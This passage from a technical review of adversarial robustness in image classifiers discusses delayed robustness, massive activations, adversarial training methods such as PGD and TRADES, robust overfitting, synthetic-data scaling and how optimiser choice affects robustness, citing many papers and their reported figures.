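The budget in this experiment was only 0.08% of the brightness range, which is about a fifth of one brightness step in an image file and 39 times smaller than the usual 8/255. The result therefore concerns images that were already extremely close to the boundary. At 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network normally has almost no robust accuracy to lose. Adversarially trained networks have some, and they can lose part of it late in training, which is called robust overfitting.

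### Delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report nearly the opposite in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. In their account, networks become robust if ordinary training goes on long enough. They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later.

Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that it began to resist PGD attacks after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. A small fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also began to grow more robust at around 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the data. They saw the same pattern in several other image classifiers and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Their attack budgets ranged from 0.03, slightly below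 8/255, to 0.20.

They explain the effect by the creases between the flat pieces of a network. In a ReLU network, each crease is a set of inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. Local complexity estimates how many creases pass close to an image:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another, and move a distance of 0.005 from the image both ways along each. This gives 50 nearby points.
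2. Pass all 50 points through the network.
3. Count the neurons that receive a positive input for some of the points and a negative input for others.

Local complexity typically fell at first, then rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, which always began before the rise in robustness, the creases moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration and do not know why it happens so late in training.

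Larger batches, larger networks and more correctly labelled data made the effect appear earlier, while more randomly labelled data delayed it. Weight decay delayed it at some strengths and hastened it at others. Batch normalisation prevented or greatly delayed it. This common component shifts and rescales each neuron's input using that input's average and spread over the current batch, which keeps the creases close to the data.

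A network with few creases nearby can still be fragile. The two-pixel function 10a − 9b, for example, is fragile even though it has no creases. A robust network also needs a gentle slope or a distant boundary, and local complexity doesn't measure either of these.

The attacks may have been too weak as well. Most of the networks trained for a very long time without weight decay, which lets the scores grow until the cross-entropy gradient disappears. Except on MNIST, PGD took only ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a brightness value by at most 0.156 from where it started, which is less than the two largest budgets. However, an appendix to the paper shows robustness to AutoAttack rising too, so weak attacks probably do not explain the whole effect.

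### Massive activations and a test with AutoAttack

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the experiments with AutoAttack and proposed a cause of region migration. Some networks develop massive activations, which are a handful of values inside a layer that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input x to the crease of a neuron with weights w and bias b is

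|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If one entry of x is very large, it dominates w·x for every neuron that gives it enough weight, so x is far from those neurons' creases. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, in fully connected networks with shortcut connections, a large enough activation can keep a whole neighbourhood of an input free of creases, provided every neuron gives the large entry enough weight. The activation size that guarantees this can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

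In their experiments, massive activations grew and local complexity fell as robust accuracy rose. But the budgets for images were much smaller than usual:

| Network and data | l-infinity budget | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network with shortcuts, MNIST | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Larger vision transformer, Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.0025 | 0.016 (4/255) for ImageNet |
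| Small GPT, Shakespeare | 0.01 | No direct equivalent |
| Pythia 160M, The Pile | 0.001 | No direct equivalent |

The last two networks are language models. Pythia 160M has about 160 million parameters, and The Pile is a large collection of text. The attack on these models changes the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the pieces of text, so image budgets do not apply. Training also changes the embeddings, and if they grow, a fixed budget allows a smaller change relative to their size at each checkpoint. The model may appear to become more robust for that reason alone.

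AutoAttack makes the image results more convincing than PGD alone would, although its gradient attacks took only ten steps each, with five restarts. The study therefore supports a late gain in robustness, but at budgets 6 to 13 times smaller than usual.

To test whether massive activations cause the effect, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero and measured how often the network's answer survived an attack, whether or not it was correct:

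| Network | Answers that survived, unchanged network | Largest activations set to zero | Random activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Removing the largest activations also increased local complexity, as the theory predicts. But it damaged the networks in other ways, such as cutting the small GPT's clean accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. Removing random activations hardly affected accuracy, so we can't tell from comparing the two whether the answers became easier to change because the creases moved back or because the network was badly damaged. The attack already changed more than 93% of Pythia 160M's answers before this intervention.

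### Reconciling the findings

It is unclear how often delayed robustness occurs in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets, such as tables of modular arithmetic, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. Researchers have had to start with greatly enlarged weights to produce it on other data. But Humayun and colleagues saw delayed robustness without such weights, and Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that adversarial robustness can keep improving after test accuracy has levelled off.

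Ordinary training methods may hide the delay. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, made grokking happen sooner by adding random noise to the training inputs. They suggest that grokking may be uncommon in practice because engineers routinely train on altered copies of their images, which has a similar effect. They also found that networks became less sensitive to random noise after fitting the training data. This is weak evidence of adversarial robustness, because random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size.

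The opposing results could both be right, because the attack budgets were very different. Suppose that early in training, an attacker must change every test image by 0.01 to flip the network's answer. Later, the required change falls to 0.0005 for 10% of the images, rises to 0.05 for another 30%, and stays the same for the rest. At Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' budget of 0.0008, the share of images the attacker can flip rises from zero to 10%. At a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy rises from zero to 30%.

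The studies may also have observed different stages of training. Vulnerability began to rise at about epoch 40 in one study, while the small MNIST network in the other became robust only after about 2,000 epochs. A network could learn robust features first, become fragile as it fits the remaining examples, and regain some robustness much later. The theorems on margin maximisation allow for this recovery, because they show only that the final network is far less robust than the best possible one.

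Batch normalisation is another likely reason for the disagreement. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it in other CIFAR-10 experiments in the same paper, while Humayun and colleagues left it out because it suppresses delayed robustness. Most high-performing image classifiers used batch normalisation when Humayun and colleagues' study appeared, so the effect may have been rare in practice even if it is real.

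To settle the question, researchers could train the same CIFAR-10 network with and without batch normalisation for at least 200,000 steps, repeating each run with and without weight decay and with and without altered training images. At every checkpoint, they would run PGD and the full AutoAttack at budgets from 0.2/255 to 8/255 and record the smallest successful change found for each test image. If robust accuracy at 8/255 rises late under AutoAttack, but only without batch normalisation, then delayed robustness is real and the architecture explains much of the disagreement. If it rises only at small budgets, long training gives little protection against attacks of the usual size. If it rises under PGD but not under AutoAttack, the network only appears robust because PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

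## Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training data do not show how a network should label a slightly altered photograph. Adversarial training supplies that information by attacking each training image and training the network on the altered image with its original label. The most robust networks on RobustBench were all trained this way. But the method requires a lot of computation and can fail abruptly, and even the best of these networks misclassifies more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack.

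### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues set the following objective:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the network with weights θ, δ is any change within the budget and y is the correct label. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image, and training lowers the average of these worst losses. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use common settings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With these settings, one training step works like this:

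1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD, using a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and use its gradient to update the weights once.

The last step treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst attack changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the worst-case input, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the ordinary gradient at that input. PGD does not find it exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from many random starting points reached similar losses, which suggests that PGD usually gets close to the worst case.

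With the attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is less than eleven, the count of ten attack steps plus one weight update, probably because the attack steps need gradients only for the image and not for the weights.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. If the correct class has a score of s, an l-infinity attack can lower it by at most ε times the l1 norm of the weights w, so the loss becomes

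log(1 + exp(−(s − ε‖w‖₁)))

The two-pixel functions ½a + ½b and 10a − 9b have the same ordinary loss because a and b are equal in every training image. If both functions give an image a score of 1, that loss is 0.31. Under an attack with a budget of 0.03, the loss rises to 0.32 for the first function and 0.50 for the second. Adversarial training can therefore distinguish the two functions, which ordinary training could not do with any amount of ordinary data.

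### Setting the balance with clean accuracy

The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses attacked images only. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error rate, and the other is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can flip. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

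L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The KL divergence measures how much the network's probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean one. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number β sets how much that difference counts.

A larger β favours networks whose predictions change little under attack, even if they are less confident on clean images. Suppose network A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack, while network B gives it 0.7 both times. The clean loss is 0.11 for A and 0.36 for B, and the KL divergence is 0.23 for A and zero for B. With β = 1, A has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, A's total rises to 1.24 while B's stays at 0.36.

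### What changes inside the network

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose an explanation for this vulnerability. In their model, each input combines a few features from a large set, and a two-layer ReLU network learns to classify it. They prove that after ordinary training, each neuron responds mainly to one feature but also slightly to many others, and they call these small responses dense mixtures. The mixtures barely matter on ordinary inputs, which contain few features, but an attacker can add a little of every feature at once so that the small responses add up.

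In a simplified example, the mixtures let an attacker move a score about three times as far. There are 1,000 features at right angles to one another, and each input contains ten of them, each with a value of +1 or −1. The neuron for each feature gives that feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0.03. On a clean input, the nine other features present partly cancel, so they typically change the neuron's reading by only about 0.09. If a threshold sets the neurons for absent features to zero, ten neurons are active, and the score is their sum. An attacker who makes a small change of length ε can move this score by at most about 10.3ε, compared with 3.2ε without the mixtures.

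During adversarial training, attacks along the mixtures raise the loss, so the weight updates shrink the mixtures and leave the main features largely in place. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the resulting network withstands every attack of a size that fools the ordinarily trained network, even if training uses only a simple one-step attack. They also prove that neither linear classifiers nor the network's neural tangent kernel can achieve this robustness under any training method. Robustness in this model therefore requires the features to change during training.

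Feature averaging is a more extreme version of the same fault, in which each neuron responds equally to every feature of its class. Purification would also fit the finding that adversarially trained networks have less superposition.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2025) analyse a different kind of data, in which robust features are strong but sparse and non-robust features are weak but dense. They prove that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the learning of robust ones. The attack here exploits features that do predict the label, whereas the mixtures it exploits in the other account are a fault in the weights. Both proofs concern two-layer networks on artificial data, and neither shows how much each process contributes in a large image classifier.

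### Sudden collapse with one-step attacks

Attacking with a single step reduces the computation needed for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, works well in training if it starts from a random point within the budget. On RobustBench, their network has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

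But one-step training can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a single pass through the data, accuracy under PGD can fall almost to zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Wong and colleagues dealt with this by checking the network with a short PGD attack during training and stopping when accuracy under that attack dropped.

The collapse is possible because a one-step attack tests only the end point of its step. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 2 on the clean image, trails by 1 after the image moves 4/255 in the attack direction, and leads by 3 at 8/255. The one-step attack tests only the image at 8/255, which the network classifies correctly, so the training loss is low. An attack with smaller steps would find the error at 4/255.

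*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) traces the collapse to this kind of curvature. When the collapse happens, the gradient at an image stops matching the gradients at nearby points, so it no longer shows where the loss is highest. The paper found that a random start does not fix this and helps mainly by making the average attack smaller, so the collapse returns at larger attack budgets. The collapse occurs even in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth is not the cause. The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions.

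Uninformative gradients are a problem here too, although nobody designed the network to have them. Gradient descent produced them because they lower the loss under a weak attack. A network trained this way therefore needs to be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training fails more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This happened on several datasets and with both l2 and l-infinity attacks. Keeping the checkpoint from the peak gave as much robustness as most of the more elaborate methods published by then. RobustBench lists their network at 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above the TRADES network's 53.08%, but their network is larger.

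Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the decline to networks memorising the hardest training images. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy started to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 stayed the same.

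They then left images out:

| Images removed from adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| The 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| The 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Discarding a fifth of the data made the network slightly more robust, which one wouldn't expect if every example helped. However, clean accuracy fell by more than robust accuracy rose, and removing more of the hard images eventually lowered robust accuracy too.

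In another test, a network trained with the 5,000 hardest images reached a robust accuracy of up to 100% on them, while one trained without them scored 0%. Lee and colleagues had selected images that networks tend to get wrong, which partly explains the 0%. Training networks on hard images alone is a better test. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a clean test accuracy of 77.60%, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave a clean accuracy of 19.92% and a robust accuracy of 8.68%, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing. On the easiest images, it gave a clean accuracy of 61.63% and a robust accuracy of 39.56%.

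Ordinary training learned useful features from the hard images, so the images can't simply be mislabelled. Those features must be mostly fragile. Once the attack reverses them, the network can lower the loss only by memorising details of each image.

### Why a more robust teacher can make a worse student

Work on distillation also supports this explanation. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked images to match the probabilities of an already robust teacher network. Better teachers often don't produce better students. Lee and Chung (2026) argue in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that the outcome depends on how confident the teacher is about images that the student cannot learn robustly.

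They identified such images by training 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and counting the training images that all 60 misclassified at their peak robust accuracy:

| Architecture | Images that every network misclassified | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
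| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

The larger networks learned most of the images that the small ones could not, so an image's difficulty depends partly on the network.

The loss shows how a teacher can do harm. Let s be the student's score for the correct one of two classes, and let q be the probability that the teacher gives it. If the student has no usable feature, s is near zero, and the slope of the distillation loss there is

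½ − q

When the teacher gives the correct class a probability of q = 0.99, the slope is −0.49, so training strongly pushes the student to raise its score for that class. The student cannot represent the feature the teacher uses, so it can only raise the score by fitting noise in that particular image. When the teacher is unsure, with q = ½, the slope is zero and training does not push the score either way. Lee and Chung prove that in a two-layer model, the noise fitted under a confident teacher eventually overwhelms the robust signal and makes the student vulnerable to attack even on images it could have learned.

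The proof requires the student's weights to ignore one feature completely, whereas a real small network probably represents that feature, but poorly. Still, the account explains why an early checkpoint is often a better teacher than a later one. The later checkpoint has become confident about images it has only memorised.

### When fitting every example is harmless

Memorisation does not always damage robustness. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study a small transformer whose inputs consist of M patches. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. They prove that the network can fit all its attacked training examples and still have a small robust test error if

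N × SNR²

is large enough, where N is the number of training examples and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Halving the SNR therefore calls for four times as many examples.

The outcome also depends on the budget τ, the largest l2 change the attacker may make to each patch:

- If τ is well below the signal's length, the network's attention layer learns to give the signal patch more weight, much as in ordinary training.
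- If τ is moderately large, the attack cancels this learning. All patches keep nearly equal weight, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal and M times as many training steps.
- If τ is at least as large as the signal, the attacker can erase it, and no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

In the first two cases, the robust error is at most

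exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where d is the number of values in a patch, ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal and C is a constant. Setting τ to zero gives the limit on clean error. At τ = ½‖μ‖, the exponent is a quarter as large, so if the limit on clean error is one in 100 million, the limit on robust error is only one in 100.

In experiments on artificial data, accuracy changed from low to high roughly where the theory predicted. These experiments used at most 22 training examples, but Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern on standard image datasets with noise added to the images. In their model, every example contains a signal that the network can learn. Lee and Chung's student networks overfit harmfully on examples without a signal they can learn.

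### Synthetic data and the leaderboard record

If repeated passes over too few images cause memorisation, more images should help. Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020 has come with far more training data, much of it synthetic. Researchers use an image generator to produce new pictures in the ten classes and train on those as well. RobustBench shows the results at 8/255, or very slightly less in the case of TRADES:

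| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also got larger, so the improvement did not come from data alone. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2024 network, which still led the leaderboard in April 2026. Another entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowers that to 73.10%.

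Bartoldson and colleagues trained the record network on seven synthetic images for every real one, processing 500 million images in total. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for images only 32 pixels wide.

They chose the size of the network and the amount of data with a scaling law. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted this formula to the loss under attack:

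loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E remains no matter how large N and D become. A version of the formula also lets B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

According to the fit, a larger computing budget should be split about equally between more parameters and more images when the images are good. The 2023 network was too large for the data it used. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same computing budget, reached 71.59%, nearly a percentage point higher.

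### The predicted plateau and human performance

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times the computation used for the record. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this. They conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures, since scale alone is impractical.

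To investigate why the predicted plateau is below 100%, three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record network. They got about 64% right on average, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

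The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer showed their original class, using their own answers and those of GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class, so most people made the same mistake as the network. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

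The close agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly luck, since one comes from extrapolating a curve across nine powers of ten and the other from three people who already knew the project. The invalid images are firmer evidence, because anyone can look at them. They show a flaw in the min-max objective, which assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. When the label does change, adversarial training teaches the network the wrong one. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training produce invalid images too.

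These images are also encouraging. Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, but fooling this network sometimes required changing what people see in the picture, so it must use at least some of the features that people use.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for the 186 robust networks on RobustBench. A direct match compares a robust network with published results for exactly the same architecture:

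| Dataset and budget | Direct matches | Average loss against the same architecture | Average loss of all robust networks against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |

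CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The comparison with the same architecture is fairer, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs and more training data. But Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources whose training methods varied, so the figures reflect those variations as well as the effect of adversarial training.

Tsipras and colleagues predicted this kind of loss in clean accuracy for networks that give up fragile but useful features. The loss has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the record network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on RobustBench. This comparison favors adversarial training, since the record network is much larger and was trained with 300 million extra images,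 which might have helped ordinary training as well.

Another option is to combine two networks. One RobustBench entry mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, 1.5 points higher than the record network's, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points lower.

### Attacks that training did not include

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies to one kind of attack at one budget. People also give a photograph the same label after a slight warp, a change of tint or heavy compression, and an attacker can search for the most harmful version of each. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The networks did reasonably well on average, but each was less accurate than random guessing on its worst attack.

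The worst case is taken over all 180 combinations, so a single severe one can determine the result, but an attacker can also choose that combination. Newer networks might do better. Some of the networks tested had trained on several kinds of attack, which was not enough to protect them against other kinds.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, continued training an ImageNet network on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The network became more robust to patterns of a different shape, but not to patterns in new colours. People classified the covered images with over 93% accuracy at every opacity tested. Training seems to have taught the network to ignore certain patterns, whereas the intended function would ignore anything that leaves the object recognisable.

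### Agreement with human categories

Even a network that resisted every small attack could put its category boundaries in different places from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on ImageNet classes. Using four highly robust networks and an image generator, they searched for pictures that two of the networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and had ten people choose between the two classes for each one.

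The four networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. This comparison makes the networks look worse than they are. For each picture, two of the networks gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched any given person, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. It is more informative that no single network reliably agreed with people. A network that shared people's categories could have scored about 86%, with the others falling below 50%.

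Stronger evidence comes from 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people detectably more often. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues built these pictures to make four of the best robust networks disagree, which made them unusually hard for robust networks.

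Reznik and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, so their study can't show whether adversarial training improved agreement. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had earlier compared ordinary and robust networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They created images on which the two kinds of network disagreed, and people tended to side with the robust ones. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring the learned function closer to the intended one, but mostly near the training images. The min-max objective fixes the network's answers only within the budget around each training image. Many of the generated pictures lie far outside those regions, where the objective doesn't directly specify the correct class.

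## Changing the optimiser, the starting weights and the smoothness of the network

Adversarial training multiplies the computation per step by about nine and protects mainly against the kind of attack it includes. Training on clean images in a way that leads to a robust function would take less computation. The implicit bias of training depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and any extra terms in the loss, all of which engineers can change.

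### Three optimisers on a linear problem

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, prove that if some linear classifier fits all the training data, coordinate descent approaches the linear classifier most robust to l-infinity changes, gradient descent the one most robust to l2 changes, and sign gradient descent the one most robust to l1 changes, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The most robust classifier is the one that withstands the largest possible budget on every training example.

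Suppose there are two training inputs with 101 values each. The positive input has one value of 1 and 100 values of 0.1, and the negative input is its mirror image, with every sign reversed. Both examples pull the weights in the same direction. Starting from zero, coordinate descent only ever changes the first weight, gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the positive input, and sign descent makes them all equal. The last three columns give the size of change that brings either input to the decision boundary:

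| Optimiser | Weights, up to scale | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 1, then 100 zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 1, then 100 values of 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Sign descent | 101 ones | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

An l-infinity attack lowers the score by the budget times the l1 norm of the weights. Coordinate descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given l1 length, so it reaches the highest score for a given l1 norm. The other two pairings work the same way, because an l2 attack lowers the score in proportion to the l2 norm of the weights, and an l1 attack lowers it in proportion to the largest weight.

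Coordinate descent's classifier is robust to l-infinity attacks but less accurate on noisy inputs than gradient descent's, because it ignores the 100 weaker values, which also predict the label. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 were added to each value of a new input, coordinate descent's classifier would be right 97.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for gradient descent's.

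Faghri and colleagues point out that their approach, unlike adversarial training, doesn't require choosing a budget in advance. But their guarantee covers only the training examples, and only in the limit of infinitely many steps. It also assumes that each step uses the whole training set, whereas engineers usually compute gradients on small batches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that batch size matters for optimisers such as sign descent. Without momentum (a running average of recent gradients), the paper guarantees convergence only with the full training set, and batches of one example can lead to a different solution.

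Small batches could change the result. Suppose two examples each push a weight up with a strength of 0.1, and a third pushes it down with a strength of 1. A single sign step on all three moves the weight down, but three sign steps, each on one example, move it up twice and down once, so it ends up higher.

The architecture can also change the bias, even when the network remains linear. Faghri and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network finds the classifier most robust to input changes whose strength is limited at each spatial frequency. They then used changes limited in this way to attack adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. With a limit of 20/255 per frequency, accuracy fell almost to zero, although the changes were hard to see.

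For linear classifiers, adversarial training sometimes only speeds up what ordinary training would do. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent with small enough l2 attacks approaches the same classifier as gradient descent on clean data. After T steps, the difference from that classifier is on the order of 1/√T with attacks, if the attack budget is chosen to suit T, and 1/log T without them. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reducing the difference to 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps with attacks and about 10⁴³ without. With other kinds of attack, the two methods generally approach different classifiers.

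### Optimisers in deep networks

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared optimisers on deep networks in *Understanding the Robustness Difference between Stochastic Gradient Descent and Adaptive Gradient Methods*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on small batches, and adaptive methods such as Adam also rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Networks trained on clean data had similar clean accuracy with either kind of optimiser, but those trained with SGD were much more robust to altered inputs. The researchers found that adaptive methods made networks sensitive to image frequencies that hardly affect accuracy.

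This agrees with the linear example, in which sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, gives a value of 0.1 as much weight as a value of 1. But the networks compared had no adversarial training, and such networks normally have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. SGD may make them less fragile without making them robust by the usual standard.

The advantage of SGD also depends on the network and the training method. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compared optimisers within adversarial training. On artificial data with few training examples, coordinate descent and gradient descent did about equally well without attacks. With l-infinity attacks, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent.

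They then trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, with an l-infinity budget of 0.2. Both gradient descent and sign descent reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test digits and avoided robust overfitting. But gradient descent did better in convolutional networks trained on all ten digits.

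The linear theory would not have predicted the result for ReLU networks, since sign descent has the smallest l-infinity margin in the example. Tsilivis and colleagues show how the architecture could matter by replacing each weight of a linear classifier with u² − v². The set of possible classifiers stays the same, but gradient descent on u and v now favours a small l1 norm, much as coordinate descent does on ordinary weights. An optimiser's effect on robustness therefore depends on the architecture.

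Recent theorems describe the bias of modern optimisers more precisely but do not establish which ones produce robust networks. Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam and Muon in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Muon, the newer of the two, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and replaces the matrix of averaged gradients with one that stretches all directions equally. If the averaged gradients stretch one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, Muon's step stretches both by 1, before scaling by the learning rate.

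Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam and Muon approach stationary points of a margin problem, as gradient descent does, but with a different measure of the weights' size. For Adam the measure is the largest single weight, and for Muon it is the largest spectral norm of any layer, meaning the most that the layer's matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the learning rate shrinks over time. In experiments on MNIST, each optimiser achieved a large margin by its own measure.

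In a linear classifier, a norm of the weights directly limits how much an attack can change the score, but in a deep network the effect of an input change depends on how the layers combine. The earlier example with 100 centres showed that the network with the smallest weights can be the most fragile. Gronich and Vardi list the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

### Muon with adversarial training

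Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, tested Muon alongside SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and reported these robust accuracies for the best checkpoint of each run:

| Network | Parameters | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 45.81% | 39.64% | 43.86% |
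| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 44.11% | 42.47% | 46.71% |
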